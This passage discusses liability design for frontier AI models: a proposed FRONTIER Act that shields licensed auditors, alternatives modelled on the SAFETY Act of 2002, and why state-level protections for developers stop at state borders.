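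The FRONTIER Act would shield auditors but not developers. If a licensed auditor carelessly approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, only over death or serious physical injury, and only with "clear and convincing evidence". They could not obtain the auditor's documents until the court had dealt with any motion to dismiss. An auditor that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without a shield, few firms would inspect frontier models, because one mistake could cost them billions, which they could never pay. The main penalty for a careless audit would be the loss of the auditor's licence, so its deterrent effect would depend heavily on how willing officials were to revoke licences.

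A legislature could offer developers some certainty without leaving victims unpaid. Certification could create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or protect a developer only from punitive damages. The SAFETY Act of 2002, a federal statute on anti-terrorism technology, limits a qualifying seller's liability to the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry, so insurance is available to pay victims up to that limit.

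A state can offer developers only limited certainty, because its liability shield changes only its own law. If someone used a California-certified developer's model to attack hospitals in several states, an Ohio court could still apply Ohio law to the claim of a patient injured in Ohio. Only Congress can grant developers nationwide protection.
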